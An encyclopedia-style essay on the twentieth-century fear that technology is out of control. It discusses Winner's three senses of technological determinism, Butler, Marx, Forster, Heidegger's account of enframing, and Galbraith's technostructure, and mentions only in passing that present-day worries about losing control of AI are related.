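# Technology out of control: a twentieth-century fear and later arguments about losing control of AI

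## What it means to say that technology is out of control

"Autonomous technology" is a general name for the belief that technology is out of human control and now follows its own course. The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave the term that meaning in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), but the belief is much older. It recurs in nineteenth-century fiction and political economy, and it became common in Europe and North America in the decades after 1945. Present-day arguments that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are related to it. "Runaway technology" is the popular phrase for the same fear, usually with the added idea that change is speeding up.

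Winner opened his book with four well-known people who believed that humans were losing control of technology or had already lost it, but who had little else in common. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum physics, wrote that the spread of technical civilisation had "gone far beyond any control through human forces". The economist John Kenneth Galbraith told American readers that they were becoming "the servants in thought, as in action, of the machine we have created". The biologist René Dubos granted that technology could not in theory escape human control, but said that in practice it was "proceeding on an essentially independent course". The German philosopher Martin Heidegger held that the forces of technology had long since moved beyond man's will and outgrown his "capacity for decision".

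The four mostly don't agree, though they sound as if they do when put side by side. Heisenberg's reason was competition between states. In his account, countries where science and engineering flourished grew strong, and other countries then had to take up both, whatever their own traditions. Galbraith was writing about large corporations, Dubos about the human body and its surroundings, and Heidegger about a way of seeing the world. A reader could accept any one of these and reject the rest. Winner called the general idea bizarre, at least on the surface, and wanted to know why so many level-headed people held it.

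### Three claims in one phrase

"Technology is out of control" can mean that technology develops by its own logic: each device or method leads to the next, and the wishes of particular people make little difference. It can also mean that technology determines society, so that once machines of a certain kind are in use, the jobs, laws and social classes that suit them follow. Or it can mean that people have lost the power to direct technology, and could not get a different outcome even if they wanted one. The phrase "technological determinism" covers the claim about development, the claim about society, or both at once, which has caused a lot of confusion. (The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since drawn finer divisions.)

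One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose that cars had to develop roughly as they did, because anyone with a petrol engine, rubber tyres and cheap steel would eventually have combined them in much the same way. A city council could still close its streets to cars, keep its trams, and let cars return after ten years if it changed its mind. Cars would have developed by a logic of their own, but they would not shape the city, and the council would not have lost control of them.

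Or suppose the opposite, that the car developed as it did because governments taxed fuel lightly and manufacturers bet on private buyers, and that it could easily have developed differently. Once most households own a car, though, shops move to the ring road, suburbs spread and bus routes close, so here technology does determine the shape of the city. Yet the voters who chose cheap fuel can still control that shape through their choice of technology. If they choose expensive fuel and railways instead, they will get the kind of city that goes with railways.

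People can also lose the power to direct traffic when neither of the other claims holds. A built-up area might have forty councils, all of which want fewer cars and none of which can act unless the other thirty-nine do. Nobody directs the result, because the area is divided among so many councils. The cars have changed with every shift in taxes and fashion, and the sprawl results from a land law older than the car. If a government redraws the boundaries, people regain the power to direct traffic.

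Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. People who think technology develops by its own logic often point to inventions that several inventors made at about the same time. Winner cites the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, who collected such cases, including the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray were both working on in 1876. Kroeber concluded that a culture in a certain state must produce certain inventions, and that society need hardly care who makes them. This is good evidence that no single inventor could have prevented the telephone, but weaker evidence that technology steers itself, because Kroeber thought the culture determined what was invented, and people in a different culture might have wanted different things.

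According to Winner, a strict claim that technology determines society would have to hold that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition behind all its social patterns, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Few scholars have defended this openly, though the anthropologist Leslie White did. The usual objection is that nobody knows how to isolate one cause among climate, religion, markets, political structure and the rest. Society also shapes technology. Japanese tools, for example, differ from Italian or American tools that do much the same job. Winner accepted these points but thought that scholars used them to close the subject too early, since railways, electrification and mass communications plainly did shape modern life. That seems right, and most of the interesting questions remain even if technology is only an important cause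 of social change rather than the most important one.

Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, raised a different objection to the claim about lost power. He wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of a weapons system controlling humanity distracts from the officials who make the decisions. Winner conceded that this made a great deal of sense. The case of Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, supports Melman's objection, since Speer offered unleashed technology as a partial excuse for the Nazi government's crimes. Anyone who says that people have lost control should therefore be ready to say which people lost it and whether someone else gained it.

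### Three beliefs that people take for granted

We call a thing out of control only if we expected to control it. Winner argued that autonomous technology is shocking because it upsets three ordinary beliefs: that people best understand what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is neutral, a means whose benefit or harm depends on the user.

The belief about knowledge goes back at least to Aristotle, who ranked craft above experience because the craftsman knows why a thing works, not only that it works. Winner challenged this belief by pointing to the extreme specialisation of modern technical knowledge. Each expert understands a small part, and most people cannot repair the machines they use every day. But someone who cannot repair a refrigerator can still unplug it, so the doubt becomes serious only for systems that no one, including the experts, understands as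 a whole.

Winner collected several kinds of complaint that technology is out of control. Some concern large systems, such as weapons programmes, motorways and power networks, that appear to grow by their own momentum. Others concern inventions with unintended side effects, or technical systems that respond only to their own internal requirements and are closed to outside direction. These complaints differ greatly in seriousness. Unintended side effects are as old as farming, and people can often correct them once they notice them. A system that no outsider could influence would be far more alarming, and far harder to demonstrate. Winner was cataloguing what people reported at this point in the book, and he presents his own theory of how loss of control could happen in later chapters.

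To argue that technology is not neutral, he cited Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, who found that enormous technical systems could not do the basic jobs he wanted from them, such as winning a war. This is a poor example, since a tool that fails may simply be a bad tool. A better example is his remark that nobody would say the technologies of the industrial age were neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. A mill owner, for instance, could run a factory that left no room for feast days without being hostile to them.

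### Evolving machines, the factory and the Machine

Doubts of this kind were in print long before Heisenberg and the others. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever, as animals descend from simpler animals. The pocket watch, for example, was a small, refined descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that usefulness to people shaped the evolution of machines as natural selection shapes that of living things. Since people always want better machines, he thought they would keep improving them until the machines became the superior race. People would then live under machines much as horses and dogs live under people, fairly comfortably.

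The letter is at least partly a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. But it describes a real mechanism, in which machines cannot reproduce without human help and gain ground because people find it in their interest to serve them. Butler also anticipated the objection that destroying the machines is impossible. If readers believe that, he wrote, their servitude has already begun. He reused the idea in the chapter "The Book of the Machines" of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

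In the same years, Karl Marx was describing actual factories. In *Capital* he called the mechanised factory a huge automaton and the worker its "living appendage". He argued that workers put their effort and skill into products and machinery that belong to someone else, so the more they produce, the stronger the power over them becomes. Winner regarded this as the first coherent theory of autonomous technology but warned against making too much of it, because Marx was explicit that the capitalist class had the control that workers lacked. Marx expected that after a revolution people would consciously plan production and would no longer seem to face an alien power.

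Marx also wrote the most famous line of technological determinism, that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate from that remark. Marx can therefore be cited for the views that technology shapes society and that most people have lost power over technology, but he rejected the idea that nobody is in charge.

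In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (published in 1909, though Winner places it in the late 1920s), no one controls the Machine any longer. People live in underground cells, where the vast, benevolent Machine brings them air, food and company, and they have grown feeble in body and mind. A young man named Kuno climbs to the surface, finds that he can breathe there, and returns to tell the others that "we cannot make it do our will now". People have let the Machine do so much for so long that they can no longer picture living any other way.

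The word "runaway" suggests a bolting horse, an image the American historian Henry Adams used when he told his brother Charles that man had mounted science "and is now run away with". Adams also tried to measure the speed. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a sixty-four-fold rise. This is evidence that the use of coal power grew quickly, but it does not show that people had lost control of it, since mine owners dug the coal on purpose.

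Peters (2017), in *O que você diz de toda a minha falácia está errado*, the Portuguese version of an essay on the term "technological determinism", found its first use in a 1925 book by the sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes, who brought it up to say that he was not defending any such theory. Reference works often credit the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929) with coining the term, apparently by mistake. In 1932 another sociologist, Robert MacIver, named Veblen as the theory's main representative in an influential textbook. Yet Veblen, on Peters's reading, thought that social forces shaped technology as well as the reverse. Schatzberg (2006), in *Technik Comes to America*, likewise found a subtle idea in Veblen that followers such as the historian Charles Beard turned into a deterministic one. A news item on an earlier talk by Peters, USC Annenberg's *Peters reevaluates "Technological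 Determinism" at Annenberg Research Seminar* (2011), still credits Veblen with coining the phrase. It also dates the term's association with fatalism and with the public's lack of control over decisions to the 1960s. By then, people were using one term for claims that can be true independently of one another.

### Why the fear spread after 1945

Before the Second World War, the fear that technology was out of control was mainly a theme for novelists and theorists. Nuclear weapons spread it more widely because a technical achievement could now end civilisation. Only a handful of governments held the bomb, so in one sense it was under tighter control than almost any earlier invention. But people were frightened that so few held it and that a mistake might be final. Winner noted that scientists had also grown much more uneasy since the war about the consequences of their work.

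Large organisations were another cause of the fear. In December 1964 a speaker at the University of California, Berkeley, urged students to put their bodies upon the gears and wheels of "the machine" and make it stop. Winner, who was a student there, traced his interest in the subject to that speech. The machine was chiefly the university, and the speaker addressed a warning to the people who ran and owned it, so this machine, like Marx's factory, had masters. Pollution was a different kind of cause, because hardly anyone had intended the harm, and by the 1970s the idea of technology out of control was central to the ecology movement. Computers raised the prospect of machines that would take over decisions as well as labour. When *The Technological Society*, by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, came out in English in 1964, Americans were already arguing about computers and automation,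 and the book drew more attention in the United States than in France.

By 1967 the subject was respectable enough for the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks by a prominent thinker. The Cambridge anthropologist Edmund Leach gave that year's series, called *A Runaway World?* The first two talks, on men and nature and on men and machines, aired on 12 and 19 November, according to Past Daily's *A Word or Two from Edmund Leach* (2015). The programme listing under Leach's name said that people ought to be rejoicing in the powers of science but were instead "full of fear", and that everything suddenly seemed out of control.

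Leach did not share the despair, as the question mark in his title suggests. He thought people had gained godlike powers over nature but still saw themselves as helpless spectators. *Comment*, an editorial in a Christian journal, reported that critics had accused him of saying many silly things. It summarised his argument that people can now consciously manage their world, that change is too quick for past experience to be much of a guide, and that purpose will have to come from cooperation with one another and with nature. The lectures are good evidence of how far the fear had spread but give little reason to think it was justified.

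In *Man Plus*, John McHale took up Leach's opening words and suspected that people rather enjoy the thrill of approaching doom. He asked whether the world really was in a runaway state and whether man "has been, is, or can be in control of his world". The words "has been" are awkward for anyone who speaks of losing control, because people can only lose control they once had. A medieval peasant whose lord made him grind his corn at the lord's own mill, for example, had no say over milling.

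## Heidegger: technology as a way of seeing the world

Martin Heidegger said that technological advance "can never be stopped" in a speech on 30 October 1955 in Messkirch, his home town in south-west Germany, to mark the 175th birthday of the composer Conradin Kreutzer. The speech was published in English in *Discourse on Thinking* (1966). Winner quoted its lines about forces that have outgrown man's capacity for decision, but left out Heidegger's reason, which was that the forces have moved beyond human will "since man has not made them". This is an odd claim, because people plainly do make technology, and much of Heidegger's philosophy of technology is an attempt to explain it.

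### The speech at Messkirch

Heidegger told his neighbours that people were running away from thinking. He expected them to object that nobody had ever planned or researched so much. He agreed, but said that planners and researchers do only one kind of thinking, which he called calculative. They take certain conditions as given, fix a purpose and work out how to get a definite result, with or without numbers. In meditative thinking, a person dwells on something close at hand and asks what it means, without aiming at a definite result. Heidegger said that people need both kinds.

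Heidegger's main example was atomic energy. That summer eighteen Nobel Prize winners had met at Lake Constance and declared science a road to a happier life. He complained that they had not asked what enabled people to release atomic energy. He attributed it to a change of outlook that began in Europe in the seventeenth century, after which people could see nature as "a gigantic gasoline station". He then considered the worry that atomic energy might "run away" and destroy everything, even without a war, but set it aside because he was sure that people would tame it.

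Heidegger is often quoted on runaway technology, but he expected people to keep control of nuclear technology, the most frightening of his day. He feared that if they did, with the bomb safely put away and power stations everywhere, they might be so dazzled that they came to accept calculation as the only way to think. He considered this a greater danger than the annihilation of humanity in a third world war, and admitted that this was a strange thing to say. It is also hard to accept, because annihilation is permanent, while people who had stopped thinking could start again.

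The speech is weak as a forecast. Heidegger said that no group of statesmen, scientists or industrialists could brake or direct history in the atomic age, but he did not look at any case where such a group had tried. He also expected atomic power to permanently meet the world's energy demand within the foreseeable future, which has not happened.

Heidegger thought people would be helpless before technology only if they gave up meditative thinking. He considered it foolish to attack technology blindly, because everyone depends on it, and he recommended using devices while staying free enough to let go of them at any time. He called this attitude *Gelassenheit*, a word that now means composure but that medieval mystics used for letting go of the world and giving oneself to God. The English translators chose "releasement". A farmer with releasement might watch the weather forecast on television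 and then switch the television off for a week without missing it.

### From a silver chalice to the Rhine

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger had already worked out the change of outlook that he only sketched at Messkirch. He published the essay in 1954, having first given it as a talk in a series called "The Arts in the Technological Age", according to the preface to the English edition. He began with the ordinary definition of technology as a human activity and a means to an end. He accepted this as correct, even for jet aircraft and radar stations, but thought a correct statement could still miss what matters most about a thing. He wanted to know what people are trying to master when they try to control technology. Those who see it only as a means will ask only how to handle it properly, and the more it seems to slip from their control, the harder they will try to master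 it.

Heidegger distinguished technology from its essence, which he said was not itself technological, just as what makes every tree a tree is not itself a tree. Dahlstrom, in *Im-position*, notes that Heidegger at first gives no argument for this, though it has some plausibility. His later argument draws on the Greeks. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and philosophers since Aristotle have listed four causes. For a silver chalice, these are the silver, the chalice shape, the religious rite it is made for, and the silversmith. Modern readers tend to count only the silversmith. Heidegger read the Greeks as thinking that all four shared responsibility for the chalice, and that the smith brought the other three together.

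Heidegger thought that making something brings it out of concealment so that people can encounter it, and he called this "revealing". He pointed out that *techne*, the Greek word behind "technology", named a kind of knowledge as well as a skill. He therefore saw technology as a way for things to show up to people as one sort of thing rather than another.

Modern technology also reveals things, but it does so through what Heidegger called "challenging", in which people demand that nature supply energy they can extract and store. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing. In a mining district, the land appears as a deposit, and people stockpile the coal until they need its heat to make steam for a factory. Peasants once planted seed and watched over it, but Heidegger wrote that agriculture had become "the mechanized food industry".

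His best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. Water pressure turns turbines, which drive machines that generate current, and a network sends the current to customers. Heidegger said that the river was now part of the plant, rather than the plant part of the river, because the power station had turned the Rhine into a supplier of water power. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for centuries without changing the river in this way. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that the plant presents the water as valuable only for energy, while the bridge invites people to contemplate its beauty. Heidegger asked his readers to compare the Rhine of the power station with "The Rhine", a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin. He expected someone to object that the river is still there in the landscape. He replied that it is there only for tour groups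 that the vacation industry sends to look at it, so the scenery has become a resource too.

Heidegger drew too sharp a contrast between old and new technology. Millers dammed streams and stored water in ponds long before anyone generated electricity, and lords along the Rhine grew rich on tolls from passing boats. Heidegger could answer that a miller who stored water may still have seen the stream as much more than a supply of it, but he offered no evidence of what millers thought.

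Heidegger called whatever people see in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock that is on call for further use. An airliner on the runway is there only to make transport available, and every part of it has to be ready for take-off, though it looks like an ordinary object. People can become stock too, and Heidegger cited talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. He also described a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather and seems to do the same work, but who works for the timber industry whether he knows it or not. The industry needs cellulose for paper, the paper goes to newspapers and magazines, and their readers form the opinions that the publishers want.

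Heidegger called this way of seeing *Gestell*, an everyday German word for a rack or frame that translators usually render as "enframing". He argued that enframing was at work before powered machinery existed, because physicists had already begun to treat nature as a set of forces they could calculate in advance. He acknowledged that technology looks like applied science, and enframing like a result of the machines, since modern physics began in the seventeenth century and powered machinery came in the late eighteenth. Historians could check some of this history, but Heidegger guarded against their objections by saying that an account can be correct as chronology and still miss the truth.

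### What escapes control

Heidegger thought that people do not control how things appear to them before they choose anything. He did not think that the machines themselves escape control. He wrote that there is "no demonry of technology", and he called the machine "completely unautonomous", because it counts for something only within the system that puts it to use. An engineer can choose between a dam and a coal-fired station, and a minister can cancel both, but neither of them decided that a river valley should look like a source of energy. Heidegger thought that nobody else had decided it either. He compared this to Plato, who in his view was responding to an outlook in which reality appears as ideas, rather than creating it. This is what he meant at Messkirch by forces that man has not made.

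Better management therefore does not solve the problem. Suppose a government runs the Rhine plant with perfect safety, charges fair prices and builds a ladder for the salmon. Its officials have weighed electricity against fish and household budgets and managed the river very well, but they have seen it only as a resource. Heidegger (1962), in *The Turning*, wrote that technology seems time and again to be a means in human hands, while in truth people are lending a hand to technology. He thought the danger was greatest when people saw themselves as lords of the earth and were about to become stock themselves.

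Enframing, as Heidegger described it, is like a native language whose speakers have forgotten that there are any others, though the comparison is not his. English speakers did not choose English, and no committee could replace it within a year, but they can still say what they like in it. An English speaker who learns Japanese may notice for the first time what English makes easy or awkward to say.

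Heidegger's view is technological determinism in only one sense. He said at Messkirch that technology would advance faster and faster whatever anyone did, which is determinism about how technology develops, but he gave no argument for this. He did not hold that machines determine the shape of society, because he thought that a way of understanding the world underlay both.

His view of lost human power is harder to classify. He wrote that enframing is "never a fate that compels" and rejected the common talk of technology as an unalterable course, but he also wrote that human activity could never counter the danger directly. He thought the danger might bring its own remedy, because people who recognise enframing as one way of seeing have already begun to get free of it. He hoped art might open another way of seeing, as he believed it had in ancient Greece, but said no one could tell whether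 it would.

Heidegger's readers disagree about how much this leaves people able to do. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, argues that technology becomes destiny in Heidegger's thought, since people can only wait for the next stage in history. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, replies that a destiny is not a fate. He cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote that treating everything as a resource is only our current practice and that "we are not stuck with it". Thomson is right about what Heidegger said, but Feenberg's objection largely holds, because even if this practice may one day end, people can do nothing to make it end sooner.

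### The interview in *Der Spiegel*

On 23 September 1966 Heidegger gave an interview to the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, on the understanding that it would not appear in his lifetime. The magazine published it on 31 May 1976, five days after his death. The interviewers, Rudolf Augstein and Georg Wolff, suggested that things were going rather well, since factories were producing and people were prosperous. Heidegger answered that this was exactly what was uncanny. Everything functioned, and the functioning drove people on to still more functioning. Caygill recounts in *Heidegger and the Automatic Earth Image* that Heidegger also said he had been shocked by the recent photographs of the earth taken from the moon. He thought they showed that people were already uprooted from the earth and that no atom bomb was needed to do it.

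When the interviewers asked what had taken the place of philosophy, Heidegger answered "cybernetics", the science of control and communication that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in the 1940s. Heidegger believed that philosophy had broken up into separate sciences and that cybernetics was becoming the framework that united them. This suited his argument because cyberneticians described animals and machines in the same terms, as systems that steer themselves using information. He had already written in the essay that physics requires nature to be "orderable as a system of information".

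In the interview, Heidegger was gloomier about what people could do than he had been at Messkirch. He said that neither philosophy nor any other merely human effort could directly change the state of the world, and that "only a god can save us". Thinkers could at most help people prepare for the god, or for the god's absence. He did not know which political system suited the technological age, and he was not convinced that it was democracy. The interviewers pressed him for practical guidance, but he gave none.

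### One analysis for every technology

The American philosopher Don Ihde dedicated a book to Heidegger's memory in 1979 and came to regret it. According to a review of his *Heidegger's Technologies* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this was partly because every technology "ended up with exactly the same output or analysis". Ihde titled one of the book's chapters "One Size Fits All". His favourite counterexample is the musical instrument. A violinist uses a sophisticated device but does not treat the violin, or the sound, as stock to be stored and sent out on demand. Lagdameo (2023) explains that Ihde's school, which studies how particular devices affect people's experience, regards a single uniform "technology" as an illusion. Feenberg argues more harshly that Heidegger wrote so abstractly that he could not tell electricity from atom bombs.

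Heidegger answered objections like the violin by writing that enframing is not a general class to which turbines and radio transmitters belong, so a device that does not fit is not a counterexample. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defends him on this ground and doubts that anyone can refute a claim about the history of how things appear by listing artefacts. Thomson adds that Heidegger did not treat all modern structures alike. Heidegger described a motorway interchange as a "thing" in his favourable sense, one that can put people in touch with the meanings of their world.

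These replies defend the theory against the violin example but leave it very hard to test. If no device can count against Heidegger, the evidence has to come from how people see and speak about things. The phrase "human resources" supports his theory, while a campaign to save a forest because it is beautiful counts against it. Heidegger collected supporting examples and did not say how many counterexamples would change his mind.

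### No test and no policy

Feenberg agrees with Heidegger that technology is not neutral, and that people who keep choosing machines make many other choices without noticing. But he asks whether enframing is an attitude or something that engineers build into the machines. If it is an attitude, people could free themselves by thinking differently without changing a single power station, and Feenberg does not think that would solve environmental damage. If it is part of the design, Heidegger ought to have said what a better design would look like. Heidegger's remarks on storing up nature's energy suggest that technology would be better if it did not do this, but he never developed the idea.

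Thomson draws a test from releasement and illustrates it with the Amish, a Christian community in North America known for limiting its use of modern technology. Some Amish people live with a new device for years before deciding whether it will unite or divide the community. They have accepted electric barbecues and refused cars. Some keep their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls don't interrupt conversation at home. This is very close to Heidegger's advice to let devices into daily life and also leave them outside.

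The Amish are a good example, but their case only partly supports Heidegger's view. They ask what a device will do to their community, which is a more definite question than any he supplied. Their community can also make a decision and expect its members to keep to it. Heidegger had said that no merely human organisation could gain control of technological history. The Amish have not redirected the history of the car, but by organising they have governed its place in their own lives.

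Feenberg replied to Thomson in *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000) that nostalgia clouds Heidegger's work and that Heidegger never applied his own method to everyday uses of technology. Thomson concedes that Heidegger's low opinion of democracy left little room for citizens to take part in design. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg later combined some of Heidegger's ideas with the study of particular designs and the public disputes about them. This is probably the most useful way to apply Heidegger's theory. The theory can alert people to what a plan to dam a river leaves out, but they need other methods to decide whether to build the dam.

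### Heidegger's Nazism

Heidegger became rector of Freiburg University in 1933 and joined the Nazi party. *Understanding Heidegger on Technology*, in The New Atlantis, records that he stayed in the party until the end of the war, could not teach again until 1951 and never publicly expressed regret. Thomson relates that Herbert Marcuse, a former student who had fled Germany, warned Heidegger that people would take his silence for continuing complicity.

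Heidegger's politics are directly connected to his philosophy of technology. In *Introduction to Metaphysics*, a 1935 lecture course published in 1953, he wrote of the "inner truth and greatness" of the Nazi movement. He explained in brackets that this greatness lay in the encounter between global technology and modern man. When *Der Spiegel*'s interviewers asked him about the sentence, he defended it.

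In 1949 Heidegger gave an earlier version of *The Question Concerning Technology* as a lecture in Bremen, in which he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers and extermination camps. The published essay keeps the remark about agriculture but drops the comparison. A contributor to The New York Review of Books objected that the phrase about manufacturing corpses leaves out the murderers and suggests a machine running by itself. The critic also pointed out that industrial farming keeps alive millions of people who would otherwise have starved.

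Heidegger's membership of the Nazi party does not make his account of the Rhine wrong, but his comparison of farming with the death camps reveals a fault in the theory. If enframing explains the farm and the death camp equally well, it cannot explain the difference between them, which is that some people decided to murder others. A defender might reply that Heidegger was describing how things appear to people, not who is to blame, and that a man who sees other people as stock is still guilty if he kills them. That is a fair reply, but it needs an account of responsibility, which Heidegger's writings on technology do not contain. Melman objected that talk of runaway weapons distracts from the officials who make the decisions, and his objection is even stronger when the subject is genocide.

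## Galbraith: the large corporation and the demands of its machinery

Galbraith had an answer to Melman's objection, because he identified the people who make the decisions as engineers, planners, market researchers and other specialists who sat on committees in the largest companies. Of the four people Winner opened his book with, Galbraith gave the most concrete account of how people lose control, and the one that other scholars could most easily check. He taught economics at Harvard, and had run American price controls early in the Second World War and served as ambassador to India.

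Winner's quotation about people becoming servants of the machine comes from the first chapter of Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967). Galbraith had already presented the main ideas in his 1966 Reith Lectures of the same title, a year before Leach gave his. The first of the six talks was called "Planning and the Technological Imperative". A technological imperative is the claim that a technology, once people adopt it, requires further changes to work. A family that buys a freezer, for instance, needs electricity that stays on all night.

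The machine in Galbraith's sentence is the part of the economy that the largest companies run, about a thousand by his later count. He called this the "industrial system" in 1967 and the "planning system" in later editions, and thought the state was becoming hard to separate from it. He admitted that serving it was comfortable, and compared people to a household servant who has learned to love her mistress and see her mistress's interests as her own. A family that judges itself and its government by how much more it can buy each year serves the system in this sense without being ordered to.

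### Ford in 1903 and the Mustang in 1964

Galbraith defined technology as the systematic application of scientific or other organised knowledge to practical tasks. He thought that nearly everything about modern industry followed from the fact that people can apply such knowledge only to small parts of a task. When a company designs a car, for example, a metallurgist can choose an alloy for the engine block and a chemist can work on the paint, but somebody then has to fit the results together.

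Galbraith's main example was the Ford Motor Company. It was founded on 16 June 1903, after some months of preparation, and its first car reached the market that October. Investors had put in $28,000 cash, and the company employed an average of 125 people that year. It used ordinary steel, which a warehouse could supply in the morning and workmen could shape in the afternoon. The Dodge brothers made the engine and chassis in a machine shop that had also worked on bicycles and steam engines, and Galbraith thought they could have switched the car from petrol to steam in a few hours. When a dealer in Los Angeles reported that the front wheels "turn wrong", Ford soon fixed the fault.

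Ford introduced the Mustang in the spring of 1964, when it had 317,000 employees and about $6 billion in assets. Preparation had taken three and a half years, and for the last eighteen months the company had been more or less committed to that particular car. Engineering and styling cost $9 million, and tooling cost another $50 million. The new tools could make only the Mustang's parts, so any appreciable change to the car would have meant redoing much of the work.

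Galbraith argued from this comparison that as specialists apply more knowledge to smaller parts of a task, more time passes between the decision to make something and the first sale. The delay ties up capital, and so do the specialised machines, which are of little use if the task changes. Specialists also need an organisation to combine their work. A company that commits so much money years before the first sale has to plan, which means foreseeing what materials, labour and customers it will need and doing what it can to secure them.

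Galbraith's argument is easy to follow, but his Ford figures exaggerate the effect of technology. A new firm that assembled other companies' parts would have been tiny compared with an established car-maker even if metallurgy had not advanced in the meantime. Galbraith said that technology increases the need for capital beyond what larger output requires, but his figures do not separate the two effects.

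Galbraith's warship example is better because it compares fleets with the same number of vessels. At the end of March 1587, Philip II of Spain decided to invade England, though he had almost no navy. He relied largely on merchant ships, and his Armada of 130 vessels sailed little more than a year later. Galbraith estimated that a leading industrial power would need at least twenty years to build a modern fleet of that size, with nuclear-powered carriers, submarines, aircraft and missiles.

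### Planning in place of the market

Galbraith used "planning" to mean both looking ahead and replacing the market, at least partly, with arrangements under the company's own control. He thought a company needed such arrangements because it cannot schedule three years of work without knowing what it will pay for steel or how many cars it will sell. A builder making a road with picks and shovels can hire men that same morning, but a motorway needs drainage experts and earth-moving machines, which he may not find at short notice however much he offers.

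An oil company can buy its own wells, making the price of crude oil an internal matter. A very large buyer or seller can influence prices, and two companies can sign a long contract that fixes them in advance. Size also helps a company survive what it cannot control. General Dynamics lost $425 million on passenger jets in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It nearly failed, but it had revenues of around $2 billion a year and also sold missiles, submarines, building materials and telephones.

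Companies pass the largest risks to the state. The government pays for research, guarantees a market for advanced weapons and educates the specialists. It also uses taxes and spending to keep total demand steady, because a car designed during a boom may go on sale during a slump. Galbraith concluded that technology drives companies to seek the state's help whatever their managers believe about free enterprise. He had spent the spring of 1959 talking to factory managers and economists in the Soviet Union, and he thought technology was also making American and Soviet industry more alike.

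The obvious gap in this account is that American companies do not plan together. In a 1968 review, "Galbraith on the New Capitalism", Bliss imagined three manufacturers who each plan to sell half the country's refrigerators. Planners in Eastern Europe had a procedure for catching such mistakes on paper, whereas American manufacturers would find out about them only when they carried out their plans. Bliss said this is more or less what economists mean by a market economy. James Meade, a British economist with some sympathy for Galbraith's outlook, raised the same problem in "Is 'The New Industrial State' Inevitable?" (1968).

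Bliss and Meade were right that every company can plan carefully while the economy as a whole follows no plan. In that case, Galbraith's specialists have less control than he thought, but this does not necessarily mean that anyone else has more.

### The technostructure

Galbraith called the people who make a large company's decisions the "technostructure". He included everyone who brings specialised knowledge to a group decision, from the most senior officials down to the point where routine work begins. He thought they held power because nobody above them knew enough to overrule them safely.

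Galbraith illustrated this with an imaginary toaster that prints a message on the toast, such as a monogram or a prayer. The idea would probably come from someone fairly junior in product development. Engineers would then report whether the company could make the toaster and at what cost, and market researchers whether anyone would buy it. A president who disliked their findings could check them only by asking another group of specialists, so in practice he would approve what they had decided. Galbraith had been in that position when he ran price controls. Proposals reached him after lawyers, accountants and economists had finished with them. He would have needed hours or days to examine one properly, and a dozen more would have gone through in the meantime.

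People can lose control in this way without any runaway device. Shareholders own the company but do not run it, the president signs decisions he cannot judge, and each specialist understands only a fraction of the whole. Galbraith probably understated the president's power, though, because choosing a committee's members can largely determine what it decides. He conceded that leaders make this choice and called it perhaps their most important function.

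Galbraith thought the specialists wanted above all to be left alone. A company that loses money attracts bankers, angry shareholders and management consultants, so the technostructure first secures a safe minimum of profit. Any profit beyond that goes mainly to other people, while growth brings the specialists more posts, more promotion and higher pay. He therefore expected them to aim for the fastest growth in sales that a secure profit allowed, with technical brilliance as a lesser goal. Governments also measure success by growth, so employees can feel that their work for the company serves the country.

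### Who decides what people want

Economists usually assume that consumers decide what they want and that producers then supply it. Galbraith called this the "accepted sequence". In his "revised sequence", a company decides what to make and then uses advertising and other persuasion to make people want it. This is an example of what Winner later called reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to fit the technical means available.

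Galbraith thought that the accepted sequence operated alongside the revised one. Consumers can still refuse to buy, and he compared the two sequences to a chemical reaction that can run in either direction. He also thought that people become easier to persuade as they become wealthier. Nobody can talk a hungry man into spending his last dollar on anything but food, but an advertiser can steer a well-fed man towards an electric toothbrush instead of an electric razor.

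Ford's cars fit poorly with Galbraith's claim that large corporations control demand. The Mustang sold better than Ford had planned, so its success is weak evidence that the company controlled demand. Critics also cited the Edsel, an earlier Ford model that the public had rejected. Galbraith replied that the Edsel was famous because such failures were exceptional. He may have been right, but counting how many new products succeeded and failed would have been a better answer.

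Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, had objected to an earlier version of the argument. According to Kansas State University's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, Hayek agreed that people learn most of their wants from what they see around them, and thought that only the wants for food, shelter and sex were probably innate. But he argued that people also learn to enjoy music and literature, and nobody considers these unimportant for that reason. Hayek was right that a learned want can be well worth satisfying. Galbraith could still say that if a company has created the want for its own product, sales of the product are weak evidence that the company serves the public.

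### A remedy from inside the system

In the last of his Reith Lectures, Galbraith told his listeners to look to the state to put beauty above economic goals and the environment above cost. He expected the "educational and scientific estate", meaning teachers, researchers and scientists, to press for this. American colleges and universities had 238,000 students in 1900 and more than 8.5 million in 1973. Companies now needed educated people as they had once needed capital, and Galbraith thought this gave them political power. He wanted them to use it in the ordinary way, by persuading legislators or replacing them.

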